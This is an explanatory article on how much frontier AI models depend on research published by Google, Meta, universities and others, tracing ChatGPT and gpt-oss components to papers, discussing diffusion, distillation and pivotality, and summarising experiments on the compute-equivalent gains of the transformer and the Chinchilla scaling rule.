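# Frontier AI's dependence on research published by large technology companies, and whether any single developer is pivotal

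## The claim that frontier AI rests on shared research, and the terms needed to test it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that sell these models spend billions of dollars a year building and running them. Much of the knowledge used to build them came from papers and software that Google, Meta, other firms and universities released publicly. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers and executives have disagreed about how much the products depend on this shared research, how quickly one company's advance reaches the others, and whether any single company changes the technology's direction.

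In January 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke online to a small group of journalists and executives. Cade Metz of the New York Times asked him whether the public would ever associate Meta's researchers with breakthroughs, as it did OpenAI. "In terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative," LeCun replied, according to ZDNet's report of the session, *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. He said that Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar technology.

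He supported this by listing the ingredients and their sources. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. Yoshua Bengio, who headed the Montreal AI institute Mila when LeCun made his remarks, had built the first neural language model some twenty years before ChatGPT. LeCun himself had argued for training on unlabelled data before OpenAI existed. He credited Google's DeepMind unit with using human rankings to improve a model's answers, although The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"* adds that OpenAI had also been using the method before ChatGPT. That left good engineering as OpenAI's contribution, and LeCun said he did not want to criticise the company for it.

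LeCun was not a neutral source. His employer, Meta, competed with OpenAI, and Meta's own public language models had fared badly in 2022. It took down the demonstration of one of them, Galactica, after three days. (He has since left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, as Smith (2025) reported.) Still, Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, found that AI researchers generally agreed with him about the techniques. But Carpenter added that even if the large companies and the startups had roughly the same technology, their products differed greatly in quality, and users noticed. LeCun said that if ChatGPT was by then better than Galactica, it was because OpenAI had spent two months gathering feedback from millions of users and paying people to label it. Competitors could not have obtained that data from published papers.

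### Three claims that need separate evidence

LeCun said that frontier products depend on published research, and that several developers (organisations that train their own general-purpose models) had reached much the same point. The second claim is about diffusion, the quick spread of models, methods, data and know-how from one developer to others. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, now lists something similar among the risks to its investors, warning in its prospectus that differentiation among advanced models "may narrow", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. People tend to infer from LeCun's remarks that no developer is pivotal, but he did not say that. A developer is pivotal if its absence or restraint would change an outcome, such as when a capability arrives or which safeguards come with it.

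A developer can be pivotal even if frontier AI depends on shared research and advances spread quickly. Suppose developer A reaches some capability in January and developer B, having read the same papers, matches it in May. If B worked independently, the capability would have arrived four months later without A. But if B trained its model on the answers of A's model, the capability might have arrived years later without A. An outside observer sees a four-month gap in either case. Shared methods also don't guarantee a substitute for A, since a published method is of little use to an organisation that cannot pay for the computers to apply it. A developer's conduct can matter too, even when its technology is ordinary. LeCun asked why Google and Meta had no similar system, and answered that both had "a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up". By his account, several companies could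 have released such a product, and the timing depended on the one that was willing to.

The question matters in practice because developers appeal to it when they discuss slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that if American companies slow by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down alone. This reasoning depends on an assumption about what rivals would do, which may hold for only some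 outcomes.

### How a developer makes a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer collects a very large body of text from the web, books and computer code and feeds it to the model in passages. For each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that came next would receive a higher probability. The aim is to minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The correct token is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, which is what LeCun meant by self-supervised learning. After trillions of tokens,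 the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet very good at following instructions.

Post-training turns the model into something people can use. Staff and contractors write sample answers for the model to imitate. Others rank alternative answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind people preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also give the model many problems with checkable solutions, chiefly in mathematics and programming, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. They add many safeguards at this stage, for instance by training the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Other safeguards are separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can therefore offer the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*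 (2026), Anthropic sells one model as Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, for organisations it has verified.

The developer then has to run the model for its users, and every answer takes computing time. According to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing infrastructure in the first half of 2026, only 27 per cent of it on serving paid use. The rest went on training, research and free users, among other things.

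Building a frontier model takes methods, data, computing power and skilled staff, and published research contributes most to the methods. Anyone can collect public web pages for training data, but developers keep their user conversations and human rankings of model outputs in-house. Staff have practical knowledge that papers tend to leave out, such as which settings failed and how to keep a run on thousands of chips from breaking down. That knowledge spreads mainly when people change jobs.

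Computing power is the input that a developer cannot copy at all. The usual measure of it is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a standard transformer a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens thus needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The bills have grown steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases and analyses from a research institute that tracks the industry.

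Money and access to published research are not always enough either. Apple has plenty of both, but in January 2026, after delays to its own AI plans, it announced that its future models would be based on Google's Gemini (Shivam, 2026, *AI in 2026*). The choice may have been as much commercial as technical.

At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a widely used index from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Meta and xAI, which has merged with Elon Musk's SpaceX, also train large models in the United States. China has more such companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model on that index, with 47 points to Fable's 65, according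 to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### How capability passes between developers

The simplest route is for a developer to give the model away. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer's products or paid interface. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Most leading Chinese developers release open weights for at least some models. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good that costs users only the compute to run. However, a company can run and modify an open-weight model without learning what data or methods were used to train it, or being able to train its successor.

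Replication, which is more demanding, means building a model that matches an existing one without having its weights. The team may work from published papers, hints about the original, or just the knowledge that such a model is possible.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This can save much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers, and it requires access only to the other model's outputs. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers are widely believed to owe much of their recent progress to distillation, though several of the leading ones deny it. The dispute matters to pivotality because a developer that relies on distillation needs another developer to train a model first.

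Capability lag is the time between one developer reaching a level of performance and another reaching it. Estimates vary with the capability measured. TechCentral.ie cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, while for cybersecurity skills alone, Epoch AI puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. Both figures compare dates that actually occurred, so they don't measure counterfactual delay, which is how much later a capability would arrive if a given developer did not build it. Measuring that delay requires estimating a date that can't be observed.

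### What each kind of evidence can establish

Citations and technical reports give the most direct evidence of dependence on shared research. If a developer's paper credits outsiders with a method it uses, readers can see that the developer drew on their work and how long the method took to get from publication to product. A citation alone doesn't show whether the method was indispensable or whether the developer would soon have found an equivalent. A missing citation is also weak evidence that a developer didn't use outside research, since companies can use an idea without acknowledging it.

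Researchers estimate how much a method contributes by training models with and without it, or by fitting regressions to the records of many past models. The experiments isolate the method's effect, but usually on models far smaller than those at the frontier, where the method may help more or less. Regressions cover larger models but rely on whatever developers have disclosed, and it is hard to separate the effects of methods that came into use at the same time.

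Case histories of replication show that a particular team, with a known budget, could match a particular model by a particular date. They are strong evidence of which inputs were enough, but weaker evidence of how quickly advances usually spread, because failed attempts mostly go unreported. The replicators also knew that their target was reachable, so their success does not show that they would have pursued it without that knowledge.

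Researchers can measure lags across many models at once using benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. But a developer can tune a model to the tests, making the model appear closer to the leader than it is in ordinary use. Release dates can also distort the measured lag, since the leader may have had a better model running internally for months.

The number of developers with enough compute and staff sets a rough upper limit on how many could step in if one of them stopped. Those developers would also have to be willing, as LeCun's account of Google and Meta in 2022 illustrates, and they may not be independent of one another, since Google and Amazon are both shareholders in Anthropic and its suppliers. Records of job moves, publications and leaks show the channels through which know-how travels, but seldom how much of it arrived or what the recipient did with it.

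Formal models address pivotality itself by specifying how developers respond to one another and comparing a world that contains a given developer with one that does not. This makes the assumptions easy to inspect, but they may still be false. The closest thing to a direct test is a case in which a developer actually withheld something, because researchers can then see whether rivals supplied it and how soon. Such cases are rare, and the developer chose what to withhold and when, quite possibly because it had little to lose at that moment. The result may therefore not apply when a developer has more to lose by holding back.

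## Tracing commercial models back to published papers

Outsiders can check much of LeCun's list of ingredients, because OpenAI published detailed papers on most of the models that led up to ChatGPT. The trail starts with the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced as a system for translating between languages. All eight authors did the work at Google.

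### How a transformer works

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original version). At the start, the vector for "sat" contains nothing about who sat or where. The network uses an operation called attention to combine it with information from the surrounding words.

For every token, the network multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, known as the query, the key and the value. It then compares the token's query with every token's key. The closer the match, the more of that other token's value goes into the result. For all tokens at once, the calculation is

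Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ is a grid of scores, one for each pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total.

Take the words "the cat sat", with invented vectors of only two numbers, and suppose that the query for "sat" is (1, 1).

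| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.58 | (0, 1) |
| sat | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.28 | (1, 1) |

The output for "sat" is 0.14 × (1, 0) + 0.58 × (0, 1) + 0.28 × (1, 1), or (0.42, 0.86). More than half of the mixture comes from "cat", so the vector at "sat" now holds information about its subject. The network learns this link during training, which adjusts the matrices to improve its predictions. The scores are divided by √dₖ because longer vectors tend to give larger scores, and very large scores would put almost all the weight on one token and slow learning.

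The original network runs eight of these operations side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, expanding it to 2,048 numbers, setting negative values to zero and shrinking it back to 512. Attention alone ignores word order, so the network also adds sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark the token's position. Six such layers form the encoder, which processes the source sentence, and six more form the decoder, which produces the translation.

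The leading translation systems before this mostly used recurrent networks, which keep a running summary of the text and update it one token at a time. Each update depends on the previous one, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in order, no matter how many multiplications the chip can do at once. A transformer layer can process all the tokens in parallel because no token's result depends on another token's result from the same layer. The chip computes all the queries, keys and values together, then gets all the scores from one large matrix multiplication. The layers still run in order, but their number doesn't increase with the length of the text.

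Restricting each token to earlier ones matters most in training, when the network learns to predict the next token at every position in a text. Because the text already contains the correct answers, a passage of 1,000 tokens gives about 1,000 predictions in a single pass. To keep the network from reading the answers, the decoder sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. In "the cat sat", for example, "cat" can draw on "the" but not on "sat". The finished model still writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before.

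The drawback is that the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, though this hardly mattered for sentences. Vaswani and colleagues' larger model took 3.5 days to train on eight chips and scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test. An earlier recurrent system from Google had scored 24.6 after about the same amount of computation.

Google's researchers also built the transformer on other groups' work. Bengio's group in Montreal had added attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014, and Google's new step was to drop the recurrence. The residual connections, which carry each layer's input past it unchanged, came from Microsoft, and layer normalization, which keeps the vectors at a stable scale, came from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto.

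### From the transformer to ChatGPT

OpenAI's first transformer language model, GPT-1, appeared a year later, in June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a network to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further on labelled examples of each task they wanted it to do. Almost every part of this method had a published source. They kept only the decoder half of the transformer, as another Google team had already done, and split words into tokens with byte-pair encoding, which researchers in Edinburgh had brought into translation. They named as the closest earlier work two projects that had used the same two-stage training to classify texts with recurrent networks, one by a team at Google and the other by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder.

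OpenAI combined the recipe with the transformer. It also found a way to write different tasks as plain sequences of text, so one network could handle them all with hardly any changes. The resulting model beat the best previous systems, some of them built for a single task, on 9 of 12 tasks.

OpenAI kept the same design for GPT-2 in 2019 but made it larger. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from millions of web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that it could attempt tasks for which it had received no special training. On a test of questions about a given text, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the test's roughly 127,000 training examples.

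GPT-3 used the GPT-2 architecture, except that some layers attended only to nearby tokens, an idea from an earlier OpenAI paper. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described the rest of their approach as fairly straightforward scaling up. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual approximation. About 60 per cent of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of this data to 570 gigabytes by filtering out poor text and duplicates, and trained the model on a cluster supplied by Microsoft.

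OpenAI added money, engineering and a willingness to bet on size when that bet was in dispute. One group had recently argued that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was the wrong path, because doubling a model's size had raised the best score on a word-prediction test by only 1.5 per cent. GPT-3 then raised the best score by 8 points, and by 18 points when its prompt contained a few worked examples. Other companies were also scaling up. In the two years before GPT-3, the largest published models had come from OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft in turn, ending with Microsoft's model of 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 was ten times that size.

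GPT-3 had no post-training and followed instructions badly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, leaving the architecture unchanged. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer, then used its scores to train GPT-3. Contractors preferred a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

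The method came from a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, so LeCun was half right to credit DeepMind. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs using people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI then adapted the method to summarising text. Jan Leike, one of the paper's DeepMind authors, later moved to OpenAI and was one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT project.

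A comparison in the InstructGPT paper helps show how far public resources could have taken a competitor. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks with instructions: FLAN, from Google, and T0, from an open research collaboration. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a baseline model 73 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for FLAN and 27 per cent for T0 with the same baseline. The test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, which favoured InstructGPT because it was trained on such prompts. But the prompts also reflected what people wanted help with, which OpenAI knew because it already had customers. The public datasets contained mostly tasks that are easy to score, while nearly half of the customers' requests asked the model to write something.

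ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said in its announcement that it had used InstructGPT's methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples. OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI described GPT-3.5 as trained on a blend of text and code, but no paper describes its architecture or data as the GPT-3 paper did for GPT-3.

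LeCun was largely right about the techniques. Google supplied the central design, OpenAI had helped invent the human-feedback training, and the last step was mostly new data.

### The parts of gpt-oss

OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-4 or its closed successors, but in August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download them and see how they work. The larger model came close to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on most of the tests OpenAI reported. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites a paper or specification for nearly every part of the network and for the software that trained it. The table lists each cited work with the organisations where its authors worked.

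| Component | What it does in gpt-oss-120b | Paper | Authors' affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Basic design | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | Google |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token to 4 of 128 feed-forward networks | Shazeer and colleagues, 2017; Lepikhin and colleagues, 2020; Du and colleagues, 2022 | Google (one author in 2017 at Jagiellonian University) |
| SwiGLU | Replaces the cut-off at zero inside the feed-forward networks | Shazeer, 2020 | Google |
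| Grouped-query attention | Lets 64 queries share 8 sets of keys and values, which saves memory | Shazeer, 2019; Ainslie and colleagues, 2023 | Google |
| Windowed attention | Limits every other layer to the nearest 128 tokens | Child and colleagues, 2019; Brown and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI |
| Normalisation before each block | Keeps training stable | Radford and colleagues, 2019; Xiong and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI; Microsoft with Chinese universities |
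| RMSNorm | Rescales vectors by their root mean square | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks positions by rotating queries and keys | Su and colleagues, 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen |
| YaRN | Stretches the rotary method to longer texts | Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Nous Research, EleutherAI, University of Geneva |
| Learned bias in the softmax | Lets attention give no token any weight | Miller, 2023; Xiao and colleagues, 2023 | Personal blog; MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon, Nvidia |
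| MXFP4 | Stores most parameters in 4.25 bits each | Open Compute Project, 2023 | Industry group including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory | Dao and colleagues, 2022 | Stanford, University at Buffalo |
| PyTorch | Software framework for building and training the network | Paszke and colleagues, 2019 | Meta (then Facebook) and others |
| Triton | Language for writing fast chip programs | Tillet and colleagues, 2019 | Harvard (one author also at IBM) |

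Of these 14 components, four come mainly from Google, one from Meta, one from OpenAI, and five from universities and smaller firms. The remaining three have mixed origins. OpenAI contributed to one of them, the placement of the normalisation, which it had used in GPT-2, and Meta contributed to the other two.

Counting the parts treats a small stabilising trick as equal to the transformer. Weighting them by size makes Google's contribution look much larger, because the mixture-of-experts blocks, which follow Google designs throughout, hold 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters (98 per cent). Those blocks also mean that only about 5 billion parameters are active for any one token. But size doesn't measure importance either, since attention takes up less than 1 per cent of the parameters even though the transformer depends on it.

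OpenAI also relied on research from outside large technology companies. A software company in Shenzhen devised the position encoding, and volunteers and small research groups worked out how to extend it. Miller argued for his change to the softmax in a blog post. The table lists Triton as a Harvard project, but its lead author, Philippe Tillet, later joined OpenAI and is named among the contributors to gpt-oss.

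OpenAI chose what to disclose, and this biases the count. In the card, it describes the architecture, which users would have seen anyway, but says only that the training text contained trillions of tokens and focused on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI says that it post-trained the model on a wide range of problems, using reinforcement learning similar to that used for its closed model o3, but it doesn't detail the method. For safety training, it cites only its own papers. The 14 components are therefore a fair sample of the model's structure, but they poorly represent the data and training that made it good.

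Models from 2026 use full attention in fewer layers. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 still uses a mixture of experts, but only one layer in four has full attention. The other three use linear attention, which replaces the grid of scores with a running summary of fixed size. In the simplest form, the network adds the product of each new token's key and value to a matrix *S* and multiplies the current query by *S* to get the output. The work per token stays constant however long the text is. Recurrent networks also kept a running summary, but chips can train linear attention largely in parallel. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has the same three-to-one ratio of linear to full attention layers.

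These changes also come from published research. Researchers in Switzerland and at the University of Washington described linear attention for transformers in 2020, and Qwen3.5 uses a later variant, Gated DeltaNet, from MIT and Nvidia. Somewhat less of the research now comes from Google, but developers seem to depend on open research about as much as before.

### Training methods and tools

Developers also borrowed rules for planning a training run. OpenAI sized GPT-3 using its own 2020 study of how performance improves with scale, which favoured very large models and comparatively little text, and trained it on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed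 DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, with the same training compute.

Under the rule, a model with *N* parameters is trained on about 20*N* tokens, which takes about 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², floating-point operations. With the compute that went into GPT-3, a developer following the rule would train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which is less than a third of GPT-3's size and more than three times the text. Because DeepMind published the correction, any developer planning a large training run could use it for free. Many now train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models cost less to run.

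Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since revised) credits the prompting version of this idea to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues at Google. They found that a model could solve harder problems in mathematics and common sense after seeing a few examples with the reasoning spelled out. Kojima and colleagues, from the University of Tokyo and Google, got a similar effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. OpenAI added reinforcement learning, which it used to train o1 (2024) and later gpt-oss to produce long chains of reasoning. Google's papers had shown that written reasoning helps, but they did not contain OpenAI's training method.

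Developers also rely on software that other companies have released, such as PyTorch. Facebook (now Meta) released it to the public in 2017, and OpenAI made it its standard framework in 2020. A framework automatically works out how each parameter should change during training and runs the calculations on the chips. Without one, researchers would have to write that code by hand. But Google trains its models with its own tools, mainly JAX, so a developer without PyTorch could still have built a language model, though less quickly and conveniently.

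### Google's patents on the transformer

An inventor who publishes a method doesn't have to let others use it. In October 2019 Google received US patent 10,452,978, "Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks", which lists the 2017 paper's eight authors as inventors. Its main claims describe a system with both an encoder and a decoder. GPT models have only a decoder, so OpenAI could have argued that the patent did not cover them. In 2023 Google obtained a separate patent on decoder-only networks, which are much closer to what ChatGPT and its rivals use.

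Google does not appear to have sued another developer over either patent. It has not explained why, and it may have agreed licences in private. A case against OpenAI would probably have drawn in Microsoft, which has a large patent collection. The original transformer code was also released under a licence that grants patent rights to its users, though that covers the code and not every independent version of the idea.

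Patents complicate the idea that published research is a common stock of knowledge. If Google had enforced its patents early, it might have slowed its competitors or made them pay, even after publishing the transformer design. Their use of the design depended partly on Google's choice not to sue. A developer with no technical lead could therefore still be pivotal through its patents.

### Whether the borrowed parts were necessary

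Some components are replaceable, and the position encoding is one example. Vaswani and colleagues tried learned position vectors in place of the sine waves and got nearly identical results. GPT-1 used learned vectors, and gpt-oss uses the rotary method. The activation function in the feed-forward networks also changed twice over the same period. If the Shenzhen company had never published the rotary method, OpenAI would have used another encoding, probably with a modest loss of quality.

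Attention has lasted much longer and would have been harder to do without. But several groups were trying to replace recurrence in 2017. Facebook and DeepMind had both built translation systems that processed all positions in parallel, using convolutions, which combine neighbouring tokens instead of comparing every pair. Facebook's scored 25.2 on the test where the transformer scored 28.4. Without Google's paper, researchers would very likely have moved away from recurrence anyway, though perhaps to something less effective and possibly years later, and we can't tell from published papers how much later.

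Tracing a model's parts to published papers also doesn't show who could have put them together. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed two dollars an hour, the final run cost about $4 million, which many organisations could afford. That figure excludes the failed experiments, the staff, the data and the closed models whose training methods OpenAI reused. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models (2021)*, a summary of a workshop on GPT-3, records that one participant compared the work to particle accelerators, because separate teams have to run the experiments, maintain the computers, develop the algorithms and look for problems on the same project. None of the thousands of universities with access to all of Google's papers trained a model like GPT-3.

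### Inferring the design of closed models from their speed

The closed models that lead the field often have no paper to trace. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) advertises large optimisations at every major layer of the company's technology, alongside prices and test scores, but gives far less detail about the model's components than the gpt-oss card. Outsiders can still learn something by timing the models.

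In September 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI did this for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, and two from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. He sent them prompts of between about 50,000 and 900,000 tokens, told them to reply with one word, and measured the wait for that word. With very long prompts, most of the wait should be the time it takes the model to process the input. Full attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the prompt quadruples that part of the work. Li therefore fitted the curve

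waiting time = α + βx + γx²

where *x* is the prompt's length in millions of tokens. A γ well above zero points to a lot of full attention.

For the OpenAI models, γ was clearly positive, about 8 for Terra and 10 for Sol. At 850,000 tokens, the squared term makes up roughly half of Terra's fitted wait of 11 seconds. For Sonnet, γ was about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt lengthens Terra's wait by 0.07 seconds if the prompt has 100,000 tokens and by 0.22 seconds if it has a million, while Sonnet's wait grows by 0.13 seconds in both cases. The results for Opus were noisier. Its best fit was nearly straight, but the plausible range for γ ran from −6 to 10, which includes Terra's value.

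Queues and routing also affect waiting times, so Li repeated the analysis with statistical models that treat part of the wait as delay unrelated to the network. The contrast between Sonnet and the OpenAI models remained. Prices are consistent with this contrast, since OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens and Anthropic charges a flat rate. However, companies can also set prices for commercial reasons.

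Epoch AI concludes that the two developers have made very different architectural choices. That seems right for Sonnet and GPT-5.6, but the difference is weaker evidence that either developer has stopped using published designs. The 2017 attention mechanism would produce a substantial squared term. Several designs that Chinese developers have released openly, including the mix of linear and full attention in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, would be expected to produce a nearly straight line. Anthropic may be using one of these or its own design that behaves similarly, and timing alone can't show which.

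The gap may also be temporary. GPT-6 Astra still had a large squared term when Epoch AI tested it later, but the term for GPT-6.1 Sol was 59 per cent smaller than for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol took longer than GPT-6 Sol to start answering at 50,000 tokens but less time at 850,000. Replacing some of the full attention with a kind that needs less computation would be expected to produce this pattern, but a change in how OpenAI serves the model could have a similar effect.

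## Experiments and regressions on what shared methods contribute

A list of published sources doesn't show how much each borrowed method contributed. Researchers usually express that contribution as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If a model needs 10²⁰ FLOP with the old method and 5 × 10¹⁹ with the new one, the gain is 2×.

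The gain may depend on how much compute a developer has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define it as a function. For a training budget *C*, the gain *f(C)* is the number that makes this true:

performance of the old method with compute *C* = performance of the new method with compute *C / f(C)*

If *f(C)* is the same for every compute budget, a small experiment is enough to measure it, and a published method helps a university as much as it helps Google. If *f(C)* rises with the budget, a small experiment understates what the method is worth at the frontier, and the developers with the most compute gain the most from its publication.

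### Replacing the parts of a small transformer

Gundlach's team, most of them at MIT, started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and the components common in recent models. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss, the average of −log *p* that pretraining minimises.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
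|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, as the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sine waves | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of an earlier activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Different schedules for the size of the adjustments | Under 1.05× |

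In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI credited published work for all of these parts except the optimiser and the schedule. None of these parts halves the compute needed.

Their combined effect is smaller still. The team built a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the older parts work well together, so putting one of them into a modern network lowers efficiency more than restoring the whole set. If so, the gains that separate papers report for their own inventions can't simply be multiplied. A developer that had missed all four refinements would have needed about a third more compute, at least at this small size.

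### The transformer's growing advantage over recurrent networks

The team then compared transformers with LSTMs, the most common recurrent networks before 2017, which learn what to keep in their running summary at each step. The researchers trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

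The 1.9 estimates the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text completely. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed it.

These exponents imply that a transformer needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.067/0.093), or about *C*^0.72, to match an LSTM trained with compute *C*. The transformer's advantage, the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute, is therefore proportional to *C*^0.28, so it grows by a factor of about 1.9 with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. On the fitted curves, the advantage is 7.9× at one level of loss and 29× at a lower level that takes an LSTM about a hundred times as much compute. The team estimates an advantage of about 77× for the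 training budgets of 2017.

### Where a 3,360-fold gain comes from

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that all the methods they considered gave a combined gain of 3,360× over an LSTM. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and text for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. That last factor comes mainly from mixture of experts, for which they took a gain of 2× from other studies.

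These factors multiply, so calculating their shares of the total requires logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of a gain is the number of times it doubles the value of a developer's compute.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total (rounded) | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

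The transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88 per cent of the measured gain in training efficiency up to 2023, calculated in base-10 logarithms as (2.55 + 0.57) / 3.53 = 0.88. Google published both methods, each in a paper that any competitor could read.

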